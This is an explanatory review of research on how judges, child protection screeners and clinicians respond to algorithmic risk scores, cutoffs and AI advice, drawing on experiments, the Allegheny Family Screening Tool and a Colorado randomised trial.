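McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that blame is one of two sources of the extra losses. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show in court that the treatment followed accepted practice. A hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every test was favourable. People should also be blamed more for lenient mistakes than for cautious ones, because a released defendant who commits a crime may end up in the news, but nobody can observe that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Fear of blame should therefore make people especially reluctant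 to override cautious advice.

Override rates give mixed support for the blame explanation. As it predicts, US immigration officers overrode most recommendations to release and almost none to detain. But bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. The judges may have thought the tool's cutoff for detention was far too low, though, and without the risk of blame they might have overridden recommendations to detain even more often.

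Experiments with mock jurors test more directly whether people blame a doctor for rejecting AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the original experiment with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US juries consist of lay people.

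Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system before choosing a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

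| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | the other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | the same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | the other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

US adults rated either dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI supported it. German physicians were significantly more forgiving of a nonstandard dose when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's advice made no significant difference to their view of the standard dose. Among German adults, the advice made a difference only for the standard dose.

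Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison between accepting and rejecting the same advice. In all three groups, rejecting advice to give the standard dose looked less reasonable than accepting it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting looked about equally reasonable. A doctor who rejected that advice went against the AI but followed normal practice, and these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. A cutoff that matches accepted practice should therefore be harder to defy than one that conflicts with it.

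These results show that people judge an error more harshly if it went against AI advice, but not how much doctors change their decisions in response. The ratings were also fairly high in every condition. Because the patient always came to harm, the experiment can't show whether people would criticise a doctor who rejected the advice and turned out to be right.

Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, worried about their legal position when their own assessment differed from an AI recommendation. One gave the example of a tool that flags a patient for suicide risk when a conversation with the patient gives a different impression. But another said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A physician who expects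 blame either way has less reason to follow a cutoff for protection.

Following AI advice may also protect a person less from blame than following a colleague's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had received advice before making a selfish or generous choice. When someone followed the advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The difference was only about 2 points for selfish choices, and participants punished people equally whether they had followed an AI or a human.

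### Loss aversion

The other source of extra losses does not depend on anyone else seeing the decision. People generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and what counts as a loss depends on what they compare the outcome with. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a judge compares each outcome with what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. If the judge releases a defendant against the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, the judge then feels this as an avoidable loss. If the defendant commits no crime, the judge has spared them an unnecessary detention, but this gain carries less weight.

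If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, the model reduces to the earlier one with $\Delta_I = (\lambda - 1)\,c_I$ and $\Delta_{II} = (\lambda - 1)\,c_{II}$. For the judge with costs of 1 and 3, a $\lambda$ of 2 gives extra losses of 1 and 3. The threshold is still 40% after a recommendation to release, and it is about 14% after a recommendation to detain. Loss aversion therefore adds a larger extra loss to the error that the judge already considers worse.

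Loss aversion is well documented, but there is much less evidence that people treat an algorithm's recommendation as the reference point. The closest support comes from research on regret. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) finds that people expect to regret a decision more if it goes against the prevailing norm about using AI. Whether colleagues or superiors set the norm made no significant difference. A published cutoff could create such a norm. But the study also finds that relying on AI produces more regret than relying on human advice, so regret could also make people less willing to follow a score.

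### Caring more about risk

A score might also change what people are trying to achieve. Bail decisions have to balance the risk of crime against the defendant's liberty, and a prominent number for risk could draw attention away from liberty. To test this, researchers need to separate any effect the score has on how risky people think a defendant is from its effect on how much that risk matters to their decision.

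*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 members of the US public. About half dealt with defendants awaiting trial, and the rest with applications for government home improvement loans. Some saw a risk score between 0% and 100% and others saw no score. Nobody saw a cutoff or a recommendation.

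Within each group, a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions. Asking the same people to do both would have made everyone think about risk, with or without a score. Green and Chen therefore used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They then compared decisions made with and without the score at the same perceived risk.

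In the loan task, the score reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Participants should then have approved more loans, but the rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants rejected 8.7% of applicants without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen estimate by simulation that rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only participants' perceptions of risk.

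In the bail task, seeing the score made participants' decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Participants who saw it were about 6 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant at a perceived risk of 30%, and about 9 points more likely at 60%. In simulations, this change in how people used risk lowered detention rates for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

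In the loan task, participants became more cautious at nearly every level of risk, as if a default had come to seem worse. In the bail task, by contrast, they became more lenient with low-risk defendants and stricter with high-risk ones. A change in priorities could explain the bail result, but so could McLaughlin and Spiess's model, if participants read a low score as advice to release and a high score as advice to detain.

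The experiment's main weakness is that one group estimated risks and another made decisions. Someone asked for a number may copy the score, while someone deciding on a loan may pay it little attention. That would produce a large fall in estimated risk and almost no change in rejections, even if nobody's priorities had changed. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because showing the score slightly reduced how often loan decisions matched the eventual outcome, which wouldn't happen if decision-makers had ignored it. Participants who saw the score also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen take this as a sign that people didn't notice the change in their own behaviour, but one might also expect this if their priorities had stayed the same.

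### Misreading what the advice implies

People could also follow a cutoff too closely, or too loosely, because they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this with 377 US adults in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw a message from an AI, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Accurate estimates raised their chance of a bonus.

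The AI calculated the probability that the person was over 21 and gave the message "over" whenever that probability was above 50%. Participants saw neither the probability nor the cutoff, like a judge who learns only that a defendant's score is above the cutoff.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, provides a benchmark. The AI's message was "over" about 83% of the time when the person was over 21 and 30% of the time when the person was under 21. An "over" message should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75, and an "under" message should divide them by 4. The table compares these revisions with participants' average revisions.

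| Estimate before the message | Message | Actual change | Change by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | over 21 | +29 points | about +4 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | under 21 | −20 points | about −7 points |
| 40% to 50% | over 21 | +8 points | about +24 points |
| 50% to 60% | under 21 | −8 points | about −32 points |

Participants reacted too strongly when the AI contradicted an estimate they were confident in, and too weakly when they were unsure. When the AI agreed with a confident estimate, they hardly changed it. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was made little difference.

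On average, people behave much as if "more likely over 21" meant a probability of at least 68%. They keep their own estimate if it is already that high, and otherwise move it about 41% of the way toward 68%. Someone who starts at 2.5% moves up by 27 points, while someone who starts at 45% moves up by 9.

This could matter a lot in court. Suppose a judge who detains defendants only above a 25% risk of reoffending thinks a defendant's risk is 2.5%, and an equally accurate tool reports that reoffending is more likely than not. By Bayes' rule, the judge's estimate should rise to about 7%, and the judge should still release the defendant. If the judge reacted like the average participant, the estimate would rise to about 32% and the judge would detain. The cause would be overestimating how much the tool's report revealed, not fear of blame or unusual worry about crime.

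A large revision is not necessarily a mistake. The benchmark assumes that the AI and the participant don't tend to be misled by the same faces. Participants may also have been too confident at first, in which case a large revision would bring them closer to the truth. Kovach and colleagues calculate that revising was most valuable when the AI contradicted a confident estimate.

The averages also don't show that participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. If an estimate above 50% counts as a guess of "over 21", their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, still well below the AI's 76.3%. In this experiment, people used the AI's advice too little overall, even though they overreacted to it in particular cases.

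### Not wanting to look dependent on AI

If observers think less of people who rely on AI, being watched could make people less likely to follow its recommendations. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw the suggestion of an AI they knew to be 85% accurate and could switch if it differed from their own.

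A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and Almog offered some of them a second job at double the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only the workers' final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to pick the people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

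Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of rounds when their switches were private and 26.2% when they were visible. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switches were visible were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In a simulation, randomly cancelling some of the private group's switches reduced that group's gains from the AI by almost exactly as much as visibility did.

Almog's model is nearly the reverse of McLaughlin and Spiess's. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer when less than 85% sure of their own. A worker who expects a penalty for using AI has a lower threshold, say 75%. If that worker is 80% sure, they keep their own answer and give up 5 percentage points of accuracy for the sake of appearances.

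The workers seem to have worried mainly about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. Almog let them choose a strength to highlight in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their judgement was 11.9% when the feedback wouldn't mention their AI use and 25.8% when they expected it to. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't make them more willing to switch.

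Their fear was probably realistic. When Almog later asked returning workers to score each other, the workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on the other person's accuracy with the same AI.

This need not conflict with the mock jurors' kinder view of doctors who had the AI's support, because the jurors assessed a single decision that had harmed a patient, while the Upwork workers expected someone to assess how often they gave up their own answers over 50 rounds. A judge could face both pressures, and follow the cutoff in a case that might make the news while overriding it often enough elsewhere to avoid seeming to follow it automatically. The Upwork workers also answered before seeing the advice, so every switch revealed a change of mind. A judge who sees the score first can agree with it without revealing whether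 it changed the decision.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different changes in people's risk estimates and personal thresholds. In the table, "altered priorities" means that people care more about risk in all cases, as in the loan task.

| Explanation | Risk estimate | Threshold after advice to release | Threshold after advice to detain | Effect if nobody else sees the decision |
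|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | sound | higher | lower | disappears |
| Loss aversion | sound | higher | lower | remains |
| Altered priorities | sound | lower | lower | remains |
| Faulty updating | distorted | unchanged | unchanged | remains |
| Image concerns | sound | lower | higher | disappears |

The Kentucky data count against two of these explanations as the main one there. Faulty updating probably explains little, because the recommendation gave judges no new information to misread. A greater concern with risk should have made judges stricter, but they became more lenient. Blame, loss aversion and respect for the law are all consistent with the data.

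An experiment could separate blame from loss aversion by showing professionals the exact score, randomly assigning the recommendation, and varying whether anyone will review their mistakes. If the recommendation still changes decisions that are completely anonymous, blame can't be the reason. A review that reports only harmful errors made against the recommendation should make people follow it more often, while one that reports how often they agreed with it might make them follow it less.

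To detect faulty updating, researchers would need risk estimates as well as decisions. They could ask some participants for an estimate after each recommendation and others only for a decision, so that being asked for an estimate couldn't affect the second group's decisions. Cases in which people start out very confident would be especially useful, because faulty updating should cause the largest shifts when a recommendation contradicts a confident view, whereas extra losses for errors matter most when people are unsure.

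Cases in which people are confident could also show whether they are just avoiding inconvenience. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which any departure from the recommendation carries a fixed burden, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. Virginia's judges face such a burden because they must give a written reason for departing from the guidelines. If the burden is high enough, a judge will detain someone who is certain to behave well, because releasing them is too much trouble. Fear of being wrong can't explain that decision, and removing the paperwork should change it.

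## Do child protection workers keep their own judgement when a score passes the cutoff?

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often keep their own judgement when a score passes the cutoff. A family whose risk score passes it is investigated unless a supervisor stops the investigation, and staff stopped between about 25% and 37% of these investigations in different samples. They also investigated many families whose scores were too low because of a software fault. It is less clear whether they could overrule the cutoff when a score had passed it by mistake. In Colorado, where workers saw a similar score with no cutoff, a randomised trial found fewer injuries to children and no increase in investigations.

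### A score with a default

Call screeners at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline help decide which reports need an investigation. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse, but staff can dismiss reports of neglect and other problems short of abuse. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), before the county had a scoring tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

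In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It scores each child from 1 to 20 using county records about the people named in a report, including their earlier contact with child protection, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health services. Staff see the highest of the children's scores. Each step on the scale covers about a twentieth of cases, so the score ranks families and doesn't give a probability.

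The county has since changed both the prediction and the default.

| | First version, August 2016 to November 2018 | Protocol as of April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | another report to the hotline or removal from home, whichever scores higher | removal from home within two years |
| Default is to investigate | removal score of 18 or more | score of 18 or more and a child under 16 in the household |
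| Default is not to investigate | never | score of 12 or less and every child aged 7 or older |
| What staff see | the score, plus the label "mandatory screen-in" where it applies | "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" in place of the score where either applies, otherwise the score |

The first version's "mandatory" label was misleading, because staff could still dismiss a case with that label if a supervisor approved. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the second version to December 2018. In that version, the county stopped predicting repeat reports, because a high score for them could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal from home is also an imperfect measure of harm, since it depends on a judge's decision.

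The April 2024 protocol is the latest that the county has described in detail, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use. Under this protocol, staff see a numeric score only when no default applies, so they can't tell whether a family under the high-risk protocol scored 18 or 20. Supervisors can override either default. The investigators who visit families never see the score, so researchers can use their findings to check the screeners' decisions.

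### How staff responded to the default

Estimates of how often staff overrode the first version's default range from about a quarter to 37%. The lowest comes from early research by Chouldechova and colleagues, cited in the county's 2024 summary. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff investigated 66% of cases with the mandatory label and dismissed the other 34%. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that staff dismissed 37% of 1,494 labelled cases. These samples cover different periods and exclude different cases. For the current defaults, the county says only that supervisors override them "regularly".

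Despite these overrides, the tool changed which families staff investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after August 2016. Staff investigated about 45% of cases in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. But the investigation rate for families who belonged above the cutoff rose from 58% to 71%, while the rate for families with low and moderate scores fell.

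The cutoff may have influenced decisions more than the score itself. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, and found a large increase in investigations for families above the cutoff. Otherwise, decisions on average followed the score about as closely as they had before anyone could see it.

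A regression discontinuity design could have tested this more directly, but Fogliato and colleagues judged it unsuitable. The tool's inputs make its scores move in uneven steps, so families just above and just below the cutoff may differ in important ways.

The county also commissioned an independent evaluation of a later version of the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and nearly all the increase came from families under the high-risk protocol.

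### When the scores were wrong

Until February 2019, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Some of the tool's searches of family records wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and most of the wrong ones were too low.

The screeners didn't know about the fault. Researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records, so they could compare them with the scores the screeners saw. If screeners had relied only on the number on the screen, they would have treated families with the same displayed score alike, whether or not that score was correct.

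The table shows what De-Arteaga and colleagues found for families with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share that staff investigated | Share of investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

Screeners sent families for investigation about twice as often when the displayed score was too low. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so their decisions to offer services suggest that the screeners were right to be concerned. Families who belonged above the cutoff were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

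However, screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the errors depended partly on the family's characteristics. A screener who ignored the score and judged the family from its file would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low.

Staff did less to correct scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families correctly given the same score. They investigated 57% of cases given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all labelled cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that staff were more likely to override the label when it was wrong. But 57% is well above the overall rate of 45%, so the label may have prompted some unnecessary investigations. Some of that difference probably reflects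 real risk, because many of these families would have had fairly high scores anyway.

The later analysis is more cautious. It includes only 41 cases with a mistaken label. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without the label, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

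Staff might correct low scores more readily than high ones for at least two reasons. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger. The procedure also made low scores easier to correct, because a screener could recommend investigating a low-scoring family without special permission but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a labelled case.

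### What staff knew that the tool did not

The screeners had information from the call, such as what the caller had seen and how worried they sounded. According to the county's summary, Kawakami and colleagues found through interviews and observations that screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score or overrule it.

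Screeners could also open the county's records, which still held the correct information that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason why staff coped so well with the tool's errors. Many screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. If they had seen a family's history only through the tool's output, they would have had much less chance of correcting it.

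The tool showed scores without explanations. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing that the tool had counted no earlier reports for a family with a long history. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the original records.

Caseworkers may also use their extra knowledge to justify decisions they would have made anyway. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed their minds, explaining that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. This criticism may be accurate, but they could use it to dismiss almost any score, including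 one that should make them reconsider.

### Does experience help?

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether staff who had never worked without the tool were worse at correcting it. They used 28,736 reports that 76 Allegheny screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Of the screeners, 11 were senior and had worked there before the tool, 16 were junior and had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary.

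Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners did. For otherwise similar cases, moving from a score of 1 to 20 raised the chance of an investigation by about 21 percentage points with a junior screener and 15 with a senior one. Senior screeners also investigated more families at every score. Some of these differences could reflect which cases each group received, since supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff.

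But junior screeners were no worse at dealing with the fault. Among cases without the mandatory label, all three groups were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. The results for labelled cases were less precise and also showed no clear difference between the groups.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how an office would perform once no one there had worked without a score. Senior screeners still handled about 41% of the reports, and their junior colleagues may have learned from them.

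### A randomised trial without a cutoff

A large Colorado county gave its staff a similar score but no cutoff or recommendation. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a 17-month randomised trial of the score with 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to agree on whether to investigate each one. After hearing a report, the team could look up each child's score, but only for randomly chosen households. Households stayed in the same trial group if someone reported them again.

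The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. The screen also showed the probability of removal, which was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. A child who scored 20 was more than three times as likely to be removed as one who scored 15, but the teams appear to have discussed only the scores.

The score was fairly good at ranking children. It ranked a child who was later removed above one who wasn't about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the Allegheny tool.

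Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury-related hospital visits. The average was 0.06 (29%) lower when teams could see the score, although the true reduction could plausibly be from about 6% to 51%.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate. They investigated about 30% of reports overall, and the score had no measurable effect on that rate, even for high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Among children the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was somewhat lower when the team had the score.

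Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left the teams more time to consider the new report. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that part of the effect came from seeing any score at all, which could have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

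There are other reasons for caution. After registering their plan, the researchers decided to focus on first-year reports, though the results are similar with all the children included. The total number of hospital visits didn't fall significantly. The trial was part of a research programme led by two of the people who built the Allegheny tool.

### Would a mandatory cutoff have helped?

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the Colorado teams should have followed the score more closely, for example under a rule requiring an investigation above a cutoff. Such a rule could help only high-scoring children whose cases the teams would not otherwise have investigated, so the researchers looked at what later happened to those children.

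The harm index is based on hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment. Teams without access to the score missed some children in serious danger. Children who scored 20 but received no investigation later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. By comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial were only 0.34 standard deviations above other children. A mandatory rule might well have helped the high-scoring children who were not investigated.

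When teams could see the score, the harm index for uninvestigated children who scored 20 was 0.44 standard deviations lower. For all uninvestigated children with high scores, the index was close to the average. The teams apparently found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught, without investigating more high-scoring children overall. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have raised the overall investigation rate from 30% to 36%, and Grimon and Mills expected the benefit to be modest. It could also have conflicted with the law, which requires evidence other than a score to justify an investigation.

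The argument is plausible, but the fall of 0.44 could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Low average harm among uninvestigated children suggests that the teams chose well, but it doesn't measure how much an investigation would have helped the children who were harmed. The rule tested was also stricter than Allegheny's. If Colorado's supervisors could have overridden the cutoff as often as Allegheny's did, the rule would have added fewer investigations and might have kept much of the benefit.

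Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had let the algorithm decide and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have fared no better than they did when the teams used the score. By contrast, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse release decisions than the algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that the Colorado algorithm didn't use the current allegation, so the teams had important information that it lacked.

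### Comparing the two arrangements

The Colorado trial is good evidence that a score can help without a cutoff. No team worked under a cutoff, so the trial can't show that one would have made things worse. Other differences between the counties could also matter. In Colorado, a group had to agree on each decision, whereas an Allegheny screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor.

The evidence from Allegheny is weaker because it comes from comparing different periods. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that removals within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points. Removals also fell by 1.5 points after reports of abuse, even though the tool played no part in deciding whether to investigate those reports. The tool may account for some of the difference, but the evaluators couldn't separate its effect from those of other policy changes and the COVID-19 pandemic. They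 also had no measure of injuries comparable to Colorado's hospital records.

It is also unclear whether Allegheny's staff became better at choosing which families to investigate. In the early data from De-Arteaga and colleagues, the share of investigated cases that received services rose from 18% to 21%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that this share fell by 8 percentage points in the later period, though it also fell for abuse reports.

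A default makes the most sense if staff tend to dismiss high-risk families even when they know the score. Colorado's teams didn't seem to have that problem. Allegheny introduced the score and the default together, so nobody knows how its staff would have responded to the score alone.

### Racial disparities

The county argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities. In its 2024 summary, it reports that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates shrank by 32% in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation and by 46% in a separate comparison. In the separate comparison, the gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince are more guarded, having found that most gaps narrowed but some in longer-term outcomes widened. The same doubts about policy changes and the pandemic apply here.

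Fogliato and colleagues found no such improvement in the tool's first 17 months. The share of cases that staff investigated fell from 68% before the tool to 62% afterwards for Black children, and from 59% to 53% for other children, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. Both findings could be right, because the Stanford evaluation covers a later version of the tool and a different protocol.

Fogliato and colleagues calculate that, at the same overall investigation rate, the algorithm alone would have selected 66% of cases involving Black children for investigation and 51% of the others. Staff discretion therefore reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9.

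The software fault also affected comparisons by race. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fault, which was more likely to make white children's scores too high.

In a Colorado trial, access to the score roughly halved the gap in investigations between Black children and others, mainly because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and the overall reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. Following the algorithm automatically would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams made without the score.

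### Criticisms and the county's replies

The county's summary also covers criticism from people outside the agency. Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants worried that such tools would increase surveillance and repeat existing racism. Some thought the money would do more good if given to families, and that affected families should have more say.

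The county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified". It says participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps and that some of their complaints were about the child welfare system as a whole. The first point is a reasonable response to the charge of racism, although the evidence is less consistent than the county suggests. But that point doesn't address the objections about surveillance or spending. A family might object to the county searching its benefits and health records even if the tool treated every racial group alike.

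The county also points to problems with the alternatives, such as the checklists that workers at many agencies fill in by hand. In a California study, researchers compared the 7% of children whom an algorithm ranked as highest risk with an equally large group that a checklist ranked highest. About 75% of the algorithm's group went into foster care, compared with 50% of the checklist's group. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an independent ethical review found the Allegheny tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

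Some screeners also had complaints. Kawakami and colleagues found that the screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different information to try to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. The county says it trained its staff but accepts that they understood little about how the tool calculates scores. It also notes that human judgement has well-known errors.

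The complaint about extra work is credible, because a default is meant to make one choice easier than the other. Requiring a supervisor's approval can prevent a careless dismissal, but it can also discourage a screener from dismissing a case that doesn't need an investigation. Override rates count only the screeners who overrode the default, so the county can't tell from them how many others wanted to but gave up.

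## How do clinicians respond to AI scores and suggested categories?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, and less experienced clinicians usually do so more. In one mammography experiment, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But most of this research tests a suggested category or a mark on a scan, and hardly any shows clinicians a score next to a published cutoff. The clearest sign that medical cutoffs themselves change treatment comes from hospital records, where treatment jumps at round numbers even without AI.

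### The 2% line in breast imaging

Radiologists who find something on a mammogram have to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy. They put each finding in a numbered category using BI-RADS, a reporting system from the American College of Radiology (ACR). ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the range of cancer probabilities and the usual next step for each category.

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
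|---|---|---|
| 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3 (probably benign) | up to 2% | another look in six months |
| 4A (low suspicion) | above 2%, up to 10% | biopsy |
| 4B (moderate suspicion) | above 10%, up to 50% | biopsy |
| 4C (high suspicion) | above 50%, below 95% | biopsy |
| 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) | 95% or more | biopsy |

By the formula for personal thresholds, the 2% cutoff between follow-up and biopsy implies that wrongly choosing follow-up is about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Follow-up usually delays the diagnosis of a cancer rather than missing it, so the ratio mostly compares a biopsy with a delay of about six months. Above 2%, the usual next step is a biopsy whether the chance of cancer is 3% or 96%, and the patient's doctor can see how different those findings are only from the category.

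Radiologists usually choose the category by judging features such as a lump's shape and edges, without calculating a probability. ITN, a medical imaging trade publication, reports that doctors diagnosed cancer in 810 of 43,628 women (1.9%) whom radiologists had put in category 3 after a recall from screening. That average is so close to the 2% limit that some of these women almost certainly had findings with a risk above it. Other data suggest that the average risk is further below the limit. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites large follow-up datasets in which only 0.39% of category 3 findings turned out to be cancer within two years.

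The 2025 edition of BI-RADS kept these probability ranges. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, however, radiologists may now separate their assessment of a finding from their recommendation about what to do, so two patients in the same category can receive different care. An AI system that suggests a category still gives the radiologist both a risk estimate and an implied recommendation. If the radiologist follows the suggestion, an experiment can't easily show which of the two influenced the decision.

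### Risk estimates from a language model

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested numerical risk estimates on 20 radiology residents. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast imaging reports, without images, and gave each a percentage risk of cancer. Two breast radiologists checked and edited the cases and agreed on the correct category and next step for each. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant.

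Each case had two versions, one with a risk estimate that fitted the case and one with an estimate that differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41). Each resident saw only one version of a case, assigned at random. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and one of four next steps: routine screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or biopsy. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

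| Share of correct answers | Early residents, right estimate | Early residents, wrong estimate | Advanced residents, right estimate | Advanced residents, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, all cases | 57.3% | 38.7% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Next step, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Next step, benign cases | 76.0% | 48.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Next step, intermediate cases | 64.0% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
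| Next step, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |

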